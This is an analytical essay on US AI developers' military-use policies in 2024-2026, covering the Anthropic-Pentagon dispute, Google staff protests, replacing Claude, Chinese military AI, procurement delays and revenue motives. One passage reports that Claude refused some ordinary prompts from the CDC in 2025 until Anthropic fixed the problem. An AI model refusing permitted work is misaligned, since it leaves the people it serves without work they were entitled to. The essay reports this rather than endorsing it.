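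Critics claim that race rhetoric makes matters worse. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe the race as a belief that may come true because people act on it. Each side sees the other's spending as aggressive and spends more, which seems to confirm the original fear. The two law professors add that a sprint may not even widen the leader's advantage, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have leaked much more slowly. Their argument is an objection to developing more advanced models faster, and it hardly applies to letting the Pentagon use models that already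 exist.

There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is a single conversation, and American chip controls probably affected Beijing more than the rhetoric did. The rhetoric has not ruled out diplomacy either, since Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI.

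The effect on American decisions is much easier to document. Hegseth cited the need for speed to justify accepting "imperfect alignment". Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him and calls the resulting bargain a "Regulation Sacrifice". Arbel and Tokson fear that the race gives laboratories "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety; a company can also use it to justify dropping a restriction.

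### Google's employees and the slippery slope

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. The signatories came from DeepMind, the cloud business and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

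They went much further than Anthropic's two red lines and demanded that Google reject every classified use, because they saw no other way to guarantee that the company would not become associated with serious harm. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarizes their reasoning. The Pentagon keeps classified systems physically separate from the internet, so Google cannot watch what officials do with its models there. That leaves "trust us" as the only protection against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, whatever limits a contract contains. Outsiders have even less information, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out about OpenAI's unreleased contract.

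The weakness described in this argument is real and applies to any written limit, including Anthropic's. But following the argument would also require Google to refuse classified work that few people object to, such as translating intercepted messages or defending military networks.

The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the protest in a memo that same Tuesday. He wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. He also wrote that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A DeepMind researcher complained to Fortune that the memo never explicitly acknowledged the agreement, and that many colleagues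 still didn't know about it. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to the researcher, but Google kept the deal.

In 2018 a petition with roughly 4,000 signatures was enough to make Google abandon Project Maven. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) asked why the later protest achieved so little. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told her that layoffs had weakened employees across the industry, and that Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff once used to organize. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

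These details make the slippery-slope claim unusually specific. Google's deletion of its weapons ban in 2025 changed little at first, but when the contract came, employees no longer had a published promise to hold the company to. Each company that accepted the Pentagon's terms also made refusal look stranger for the next. The DeepMind researcher expects the pattern to continue. He told Fortune that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, but that contracts with few constraints set a precedent for more capable systems, and that companies will struggle to tighten the terms later. Amnesty International had already called Google's deletion a dangerous precedent in 2025, and Human Rights Watch had said it showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

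The claim fits Google's record well but other companies' records less well. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in 2024 and accepted "any lawful purposes" in 2026, which looks like a steady loosening. Then customers boycotted ChatGPT, Altman apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company reopened parts of it. By November its public policy was, on paper, stricter about weapons than the 2024 text. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon but kept two, though keeping them did the company considerable harm. Google itself once tightened its rules, when it wrote its list of bans after the Maven protests.

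A simpler explanation for the similar contracts is that the Pentagon, a very large customer, demanded the same clause from every company. Microsoft and Amazon, which had sold it cloud computing for years and had no list of promises like Google's to delete, also signed. Google might well have signed in 2026 even if its old promises had still been on its website, but it would have had to break them publicly, in front of the employees who had fought for them.

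## Does a developer's refusal cede ground to China?

An American developer that turns down military work can help China only indirectly, by leaving the armed forces of the United States or its allies with worse AI than they would have had if it had accepted. Whether the refusal cedes ground to China therefore depends on how much weaker one company's refusal leaves those forces.

The answer depends on how many companies refuse and how much they refuse. If one of four capable developers declines a job, officials can ask the other three, but they have no alternative if all four decline. A company that rejects all defense work also withholds translation, logistics software and intelligence analysis, whereas Anthropic rejected two uses in 2026 and was willing to keep supplying the rest. Executives who warn about China mostly argue against refusing defense work in general, which none of the four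 developers that had loosened their rules was doing by 2026.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and only the relationships between them matter. Suppose the best available model is worth 100 points a month to an armed force, a model is worth 2 points a month less for each month it lags behind the best, and having no model is worth nothing. Over two years the force could get 2,400 points, but its supplier refuses to continue at the start. Officials need *s* months to install a replacement, which is *g* months behind the refusing company's newest model.

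If the force loses the old model at once, it has no model for *s* months and then a slightly worse one for the remaining 24 − *s*. The loss is 100*s* + 2*g*(24 − *s*) points. If the force can keep running the old model during the switch but gets no newer versions, the old model gradually falls behind, by *s*/2 months on average. The loss during the switch is then only *s*² points instead of 100*s*.

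If a replacement lags by two months and takes six months to install, an abrupt switch loses 600 + 72 = 672 points, or 28% of the total, compared with 36 + 72 = 108 points, or 4.5%, for an orderly switch.

| Who refuses, and what | Months to switch | Replacement's lag | Old model during the switch | Benefit lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four suppliers, all work | 0 (replacement already in place) | 2 months | Not needed | 4% |
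| One of four suppliers, all work | 6 | 2 months | Keeps running | 4.5% |
| One of four suppliers, all work | 6 | 2 months | Stops at once | 28% |
| Sole supplier, all work | 18 | 12 months | Keeps running | 19.5% |
| Sole supplier, all work | 18 | 12 months | Stops at once | 81% |
| All suppliers, all work | No replacement | None | Stops at once | 100% |
| Sole supplier, two uses worth 5% of the benefit | No replacement | None | Keeps running for everything else | 5% |

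Going without a model for a time does serious harm here, compared with the little harm done by using a slightly worse one. A sole supplier's refusal does serious harm even if the switch is orderly, because the replacement is worse and takes longer to arrive. The loss from refusing two uses can't exceed the value of those uses, even if nobody else will support them. But someone who expects autonomous weapons to decide the next major war would value them at far more than 5%.

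Real losses would be more uneven, depending on the timing and the task. Six months without a good model matter much more if a war starts in the second month. In some work, such as finding flaws in software, the newest model may succeed where one from two months earlier fails completely, so a small lag could cause a loss of more than 4 points. The 100% loss is an upper limit, because the Pentagon could fall back on a model like Llama, which it can download and keep whatever Meta later decides.

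### "If I don't, someone else will"

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, examines a common excuse for taking objectionable work. A scientist considering a job in chemical and biological weapons research may reason that if he refuses, someone else will take it and the weapons will exist anyway. Glover thought this reasoning sometimes succeeds, at least for people who judge actions by their results, but he pointed out that a refusal can also have side effects, such as influencing what other people do.

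Applied to AI developers, the reasoning both supports and undermines refusal. If another supplier can easily step in, a refusal doesn't harm national defense, but it doesn't prevent the use the developer objects to either. If nobody else can step in, the refusal prevents that use but harms the military.

A developer that loosens its rules can't easily argue both that the military would get the technology anyway and that the military would be dangerously weak without it. Anthropic also can't reassure critics that the Pentagon can switch to another model while claiming that its own limits will keep Americans safe from mass surveillance.

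Pete Hegseth's position in February 2026 had the same tension. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he reminded Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon had other vendors, but also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act. That would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threat makes sense only if Claude was hard to replace, at least for a while. Three days later, Donald Trump wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it" in a post that also gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and threatened Anthropic with legal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime.

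Refusals can have the side effects that Glover had in mind. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that the surveillance guardrails OpenAI added after the backlash to its deal were like those Anthropic had wanted. OpenAI might not have faced that backlash if Anthropic had quietly signed. Anthropic's refusal probably influenced the terms on which OpenAI supplied AI to the Pentagon, though it did not stop the Pentagon from getting it.

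The effect of one company's refusal also depends on what the others decide. If four developers each refuse because they are sure the other three will sell, the military has no seller. But all four may end up doing work that none of them likes if each sells because the others would.

### Maven after Google left

Project Maven, the drone-footage program, is the best-known case of one company taking over work that another gave up. When Google let its contract expire after the 2018 protests, Palantir took over. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, Google's contract had been worth a few million dollars, while Palantir's "Maven investment" has since grown to $13 billion. It is unclear what that figure covers, but Maven evidently became far larger than the project Google left. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that by March 2026 the software,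 now called the Maven Smart System, was helping to find and rank targets in Iran.

Google's departure may have delayed Maven, since Palantir had to take over work that Google's engineers knew well, but nobody can know how the program would have developed if Google had stayed. Any delay had stopped mattering long before the war with Iran, and China gained nothing lasting from it. Employees who opposed the program kept Google out of it for some years but did not prevent AI-assisted targeting, as some had hoped to do.

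Maven is a weaker guide to the effect of a refusal today. In 2018 many companies could probably have built software to recognize objects in video. Only a handful can train a leading language model, so a refusal by one of them removes a larger share of possible suppliers.

In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after it had already advanced in the competition. This was a smaller test of whether the Pentagon can replace a developer that refuses. Google cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg and described by The Next Web showed that an internal ethics review preceded the withdrawal. A contest is designed to have several entrants, so one withdrawal removes only one possible design. Two months later, Google agreed to supply its general-purpose models for classified work, which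 shows that a company can refuse to build a particular weapon and still contribute a great deal to defense.

### Replacing Claude

Claude was much harder to replace than Google's share of Maven. Four American developers were selling models to the Pentagon in early 2026, but Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. Anthropic had met the security requirements for that work in late 2024, before anyone else. An official told Axios that competing models "are just behind", according to Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics*. Claude's lead on the classified networks therefore came largely from security approvals and installation.

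One official predicted that disentangling Claude would be an enormous pain. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that if the government severed ties with Anthropic, it would need "an orderly replacement".

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the ban on Claude. Yet the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on CBS News reporting. Trump's phase-out period allowed this and spared commanders the worst outcome in the worked example, a sudden loss of the old model with no replacement ready.

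A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model is simple. The surrounding work takes longer because staff have to disconnect Claude from each tool that relies on it, and the new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months at the Pentagon.

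Kahn also expected a somewhat higher risk, early on, that users would trust a replacement model too much. Officers who had worked with Claude for months knew which kinds of answers to double-check, but a new model makes different mistakes. The heaviest users, who had built their own ways of working around Claude's weaknesses, would be the most exposed. This suggests that a replacement of equal quality can still perform worse for a time.

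The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude slipped twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026):

- Hegseth's announcement of February 27 allowed six months, which would have ended on August 27.
- A memo of March 6 from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, allowed 180 days, until September 2.
- A nearly identical memo from Davies, dated April 2, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29.

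Orders also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Some contractors may not have known what to report, because software companies build on one another's products and a buyer can't always tell which AI model a product uses.

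Davies said units could keep Claude beyond the deadline for critical national security work if "no viable alternative exists" and they submitted a plan to reduce the risks (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Only Davies could approve an exemption, according to CBS News. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected a flurry of requests. The exemption shows that in March the Pentagon was not sure every unit could manage without Claude, though it doesn't prove that any unit was unable to.

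Some parts of the military moved quickly. By March 20 the Marine Corps had decided to use Maven without Claude, according to Marine officer Arlon Smith in Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The Maven work had moved to other models months before September 10, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

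Michael called the transition "great". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either. He had led the failed talks, so he had good reason to praise the replacements, and he offered no test results. His timetable is stronger evidence than his opinion of the models. About six and a half months after the ban, most of the work was running on other models, and the old one had stayed available during the switch. This is closest to the worked example's orderly replacement of one supplier among four, with a loss of a few percent. The true figure could be higher, since the switch began in the middle of a war.

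It is also debatable how much of the disruption Anthropic's refusal caused. The company had declined two uses that the Pentagon denied wanting. According to the District Court, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. If officials had kept the old terms, they would have lost at most those two uses, but they chose to remove Claude from everything.

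Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that a force should not depend on a supplier that attaches conditions, and that replacing it was prudent. A developer that expects this reaction also has to count it among the consequences of refusing. That is fair, but the Pentagon chose to react this way. The months of removal work are evidence of how much effort it would accept to avoid Anthropic's conditions, but very little evidence of the military value of the two uses.

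Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the lead among developers changes from month to month. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, also saw the underlying problem as "dependency on single suppliers". A bankruptcy, a security breach or a disappointing new version could have put the Pentagon in the same position as a refusal.

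### The Anthropic model that agencies still wanted

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies were trying to get a newer Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that model, Mythos, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. The company briefed officials across the government before releasing Mythos externally and later gave government partners access. Around the same time, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited by the District Court.

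Trump's national security memorandum of June 5 ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. It also allowed narrow waivers for pressing needs, which Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) links to the NSA's use of Mythos. Later that month, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies clamoring for new AI tools while the White House stayed silent. At about that time, CISA, the government's civilian cyberdefense agency, obtained full access to a preview version of Mythos, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

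This interest suggests that replacement models were less adequate in cybersecurity than in the work Claude had been doing for Maven. An agency with an equally good alternative would have had little reason to seek a model from a supplier the president had banned. The evidence is indirect, and agencies may just have wanted to try every strong model they could get.

Anthropic was willing to supply Mythos, but the government limited access to it. Parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version after the White House imposed limits, according to a June 24 report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The White House may have had sound security reasons. But if American cyber capabilities suffered in this case, the cause was the government's decision rather than a developer's refusal.

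The administration had still not settled its view by autumn. In early September the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A district judge had ruled for the company in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

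### What China's army uses

None of these events changed which models the Chinese military could get. The researchers whose work with Llama came to light in 2024 had used an early version of the model with 13 billion parameters. Reuters reported that they trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. This small experiment is better evidence of Chinese researchers' interest in language models than of what the army could do with them.

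Chinese models have since given the army less reason to use American ones. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models far more often than Alibaba's. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Procurement notices record what an army hopes to buy, and a vehicle on display is partly advertising, so neither shows how well the systems work. But an army that can download a capable Chinese model and run it on its own computers doesn't need an American supplier.

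As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. American decisions affect that gap. Chip controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use. When American companies publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, they help those developers. Thieves could also copy an unpublished model if a company guarded it badly.

Restricting the Pentagon's use of AI doesn't give Chinese developers chips or training methods. Anthropic's two limits gave DeepSeek neither, and Google's 2018 ban on weapons work didn't help Chinese engineers build weapons. Chinese researchers had already ignored Llama's ban on military use, so loosening it for American agencies changed nothing for them.

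If officials can't use Anthropic's best model and have to use OpenAI's instead, they probably still have a better model than the Chinese army does. A refusal would cede ground to China if it set American forces back by more than their lead over Chinese forces, or if it stopped them from doing something important that Chinese forces could do. A joint refusal by developers to work on autonomous weapons might stop them in this way in a future war. Anthropic's refusal alone didn't, because OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to supply the Pentagon on broader terms, and specialist arms companies build autonomous weapons without needing these developers' language models.

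For a lead in models to help the military, the better models also have to reach the troops. If Chinese models are a few months behind and the Pentagon takes longer than that to approve a new one, American officers may be using software no better than what their Chinese counterparts can already get. Outsiders can't say which side would come out ahead, because delays in getting new models to Chinese units are much harder to observe and less well documented than the American ones.

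### What slows the Pentagon down

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth mostly blamed slow adoption on the Pentagon itself. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes passages in which he complained of old computer systems and "bureaucratic blockers" and asserted that the American military already led its adversaries in adopting AI. Michael conceded that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". Hegseth also objected to vendors' usage policies, but as only one of many obstacles.

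The most detailed account is *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. It compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI with what Hegseth had ordered them to do. The widest gap was in authorization, the security approval software needs before it can run on a military network. Hegseth's target is 30 days, but all three services routinely take three to six months, and sometimes longer.

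The Army's problem is worse because its computers range from office clouds to devices that soldiers carry into the field without a connection. Approval for the office network doesn't extend to the field, so each setting needs its own assessment. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive some requirements, but Courtney notes that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused delays.

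Data is another obstacle. A model trained on the Navy's sonar recordings is of little use to the Army until someone retrains it on the Army's data, which may have different labels, formats and access rules. Pentagon rules also require testers to check a model on data that its contractor did not use for training, and the testers may have to reformat that data first.

The services don't have to accept one another's tests, either. Courtney gives the example of a program that predicts when aircraft engines will need maintenance. If the Air Force had certified it and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would start a separate evaluation and would not have to read the Air Force's results. Some new testing would be sensible because ship turbines differ from jet engines, but Courtney objects that the services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough, even when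 two uses are nearly the same.

Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office had already found a more basic gap in 2023, when they reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on how its components should buy AI. The Air Force wrote a detailed guidebook with MIT, but the advice is informal and program offices follow it unevenly. The Army usually buys AI as part of a particular vehicle or aircraft, so separate offices may pay for similar software that doesn't work together. Courtney concludes that neither Hegseth's orders nor the defense law Congress passed in December 2025 fully closes these gaps.

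Then people have to learn to use the tools. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had more than 800,000 users within about a month of its launch, out of roughly three million people with access, but having an account doesn't mean using it well. One official told Vincent that he now turns staff away if they bring him work they haven't run through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems.

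That comparison implies a twelvefold difference, though it is one person's estimate of ordinary office work. The official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't read his email, connect to other software or let him build agents. He didn't blame the quality of the government's models. A different vendor wouldn't remove those limits, and Anthropic's usage policy had nothing to do with them.

Some delays are worthwhile because they allow time for testing. Congress's new law requires defenses against tampering with models and leaks of the data they handle, and a commander under attack would want those defenses to have been checked. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he was all for speed, but that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

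A model's refusals can also hinder government work. In 2025 Claude would not answer some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the District Court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. This is a real drawback of restrictions, but it involved a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic had not adapted for government work.

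These obstacles appear to have slowed military AI far more than vendors' refusals have. Authorization alone can delay military use of every supplier's models by three to six months after public release. At the rate in the worked example, that is a loss of 6 to 12 points a month, compared with 4 points for switching to a competitor whose model is two months behind. The delay also recurs with each new model, whereas Claude was replaced only once. Researchers have not measured either loss in the field, so the comparison can only support a ranking.

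The two problems also make each other worse. Claude was difficult to replace partly because no competing model had been approved for classified networks and approval takes so long. In the worked example, if the Pentagon could install a replacement in one month instead of six, an abrupt refusal by one of four suppliers would eliminate 8% of the benefit instead of 28%. A government worried about refusals could therefore protect itself by having several models approved and ready, whatever restrictions their developers keep.

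## Is defense revenue the motive?

One developer's refusal does little to help China, so critics suspect that the executives who warned about China loosened their rules for other reasons. Critics most often cite money from the Pentagon.

Outsiders can only infer a company's motive from evidence such as whether it changed its rules when a contract required it to, whether the sums were large enough to matter, what its executives wrote in private, and what it did when a principle would cost it money. Even good evidence may not point to a single motive, because several people usually shape such a decision. A salesperson in Google's cloud business and a researcher at DeepMind might support the same change for unrelated reasons.

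### What the contracts are worth

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Breaking Defense, 2025). The office wanted the four companies to build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for "a variety of mission areas", according to MeriTalk. The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), so each is worth at most an average of $100 million a year. The real figure could be much lower, because the Pentagon pays the full amount only if it takes up every option. Kelly (2025), a vice president in Google's public-sector business, called Google's award a "$200 million-ceiling contract".

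How much $100 million matters to Anthropic depends on the date. In the second quarter of 2025, just before the award, the company took in $787 million. A year later, it took in more than $11.5 billion in a quarter, according to documents seen by Fortune (2026). By the end of October 2026, its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, and Anthropic calculates its own from 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions.

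Anthropic's expected revenue for 2025 was about $10 billion, according to *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also cites an August 2026 CNBC report that put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than $400 billion in revenue for 2025.

| Developer and period | Annual revenue | $100 million as a share |
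|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2025, times four | $3.1 billion | 3.2% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $10 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic, run rate in October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% |
| OpenAI, annualized, August 2026 | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | over $400 billion | under 0.03% |

A young company would work hard to keep a customer worth 3% of sales, so the contract may have mattered to Anthropic when it signed. It hardly matters now, because Anthropic has agreed to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, almost all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes. The Pentagon's $100 million would cover about 12 hours of that. OpenAI's 2025 award, at least, is also too small to support Jacobin's suggestion that the company courts the military to cover its losses.

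Anthropic reported in its IPO prospectus that government agency contracts made up less than 1% of its revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The ban on Claude had probably reduced that share, and the figure would not include purchases of Claude by defense contractors for their own staff.

Google has a larger defense business. In December 2022 it won part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, according to The Next Web. But even the whole contract, paid in one year, would have added only about 2% to Alphabet's revenue.

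Future contracts could be worth far more. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That is about eleven times what Paul Scharre counted for all the Pentagon's AI research and development in 2020, though the two figures cover different things. Much of the money would presumably buy drones and other hardware. A developer that won 1% of the request would receive $546 million a year, equal to 1.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and one that won 10% would receive the equivalent of almost 14%. Executives who saw Maven grow after Google left had reason to consider later contracts as well as the first.

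### Dates and documents

Each company loosened its rules before it won its award: OpenAI by about 17 months, Anthropic by 13 and Google by five. A company can hardly sell what its own rules forbid, so this order is to be expected whether the motive was revenue or something else.

Google probably didn't have to delete its bans on weapons and surveillance to get its 2025 award. It had won its share of the cloud contract while the bans were still in force. In July 2025, Anthropic won a contract with the same ceiling as Google's 2025 award while keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google may have deleted its bans with later contracts in mind, since the Pentagon began to demand "any lawful use" terms within a year.

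OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" uses was a more obvious obstacle to defense work, and a company spokesperson named planned work with DARPA as a reason for removing it. That is evidence that OpenAI wanted defense work, though not necessarily for the money. Revenue explains Meta's change least well, because Meta gives Llama away and received none of the four awards.

Internal documents from 2024 might show whether revenue was the motive, but those that courts and journalists have made public concern later decisions. The most revealing is a memo Dario Amodei sent to Anthropic's staff on February 27, 2026, which The Information published and the government later cited in court. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported President Trump, had supported AI regulation and had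 kept its red lines. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He may have been more candid with his staff than in public, but he was also describing a rival to employees he needed to keep. The memo is therefore decent evidence of what Amodei thought the dispute was about but a poor guide to why OpenAI signed.

### Gains beyond the contract

A small contract can be commercially valuable if it opens a larger market. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A competitor that starts late has to go through the same process, and contractors meanwhile build their products on the models already approved. The 2025 awards also, in effect, paid the developers to learn what the Pentagon might buy next. The Pentagon's AI office said the awards would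 help them understand national security problems, MeriTalk reported.

Pricing in the civilian market suggests that developers wanted this kind of position. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for a token $1, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies at the same price. Both companies were presumably seeking users, goodwill or future sales rather than immediate revenue.

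The government's goodwill could be worth more to AI developers than any of the contracts, because the government influences the price of what they need most. It approves power plants, decides who may buy advanced chips and can restrict the export of models. A policy that cut Anthropic's computing bill by 1% in the year from October 2026 would save about $700 million. The Pentagon contract could have paid at most a seventh of that in a year. OpenAI has as much reason to want the government's goodwill, since Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed called for far more data centers and power plants.

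Showing that defense work earns a company such favors is much harder. Anthropic had supplied the military for almost two years when the government turned against it. In June 2026, the company had to temporarily switch off its two most advanced models to comply with an export control order. According to Semafor, officials had worried that users could get around the guardrails on one of them, Fable 5. The Pentagon's complaint was different, so the order does not prove that the government held a grudge. It does show that federal decisions can affect much more of a developer's business than its government sales.

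The fight over the Pentagon's terms gives the best idea of what a developer might pay to avoid angering the government. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that if the government's measures took full effect, it feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the disputed contract could pay in a year.

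The damage had started to spread beyond defense work before a judge suspended the measures on March 26. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Pete Hegseth had announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have covered Google, which sells to the Pentagon and by April was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Anthropic argued that the formal designation was narrower and affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

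A company seeking emergency relief in court has an incentive to estimate its losses high. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation in a parallel case and called the financial risk to Anthropic "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's revenue then rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. The dispute didn't cripple the company, though growth that fast could hide a loss of a few billion dollars.

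In October Anthropic still warned investors in its IPO filing that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its positions on AI safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In these filings, lawyers list anything that might go wrong, so a warning doesn't mean the harm is likely.

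Fear of exclusion can explain decisions made after February 2026, such as Google's agreement in April to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". It explains the changes of 2024 and early 2025 poorly, because no American AI developer had yet been excluded in this way.

### When principle cost money

Anthropic refused to sign even though it knew what it could lose, which a company that cared only about revenue would not have done. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened on February 24 to cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Amodei publicly refused two days later. After Hegseth announced the punishment, Anthropic wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

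But refusing also had commercial benefits. Anthropic's conflicts with the White House mostly improved its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire, according to Semafor, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed. As a marketing plan, refusing would have been reckless, because nobody could have known in February that the gains would outweigh a threatened loss of billions. Refusing was easier for Anthropic, though, than it would have been for a company that depends on government work. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle.

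Anthropic's legal form also gave its leaders some room to forgo revenue, though it did not require them to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions during the talks, so it was willing to concede a lot to keep the customer.

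Anthropic's less publicized decision to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party may be better evidence of sincerity. Amodei wrote in his February statement that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by doing so. If his figure is roughly right, Anthropic gave up more than the whole Pentagon contract was worth in order to act on the belief that authoritarian states shouldn't have the best AI.

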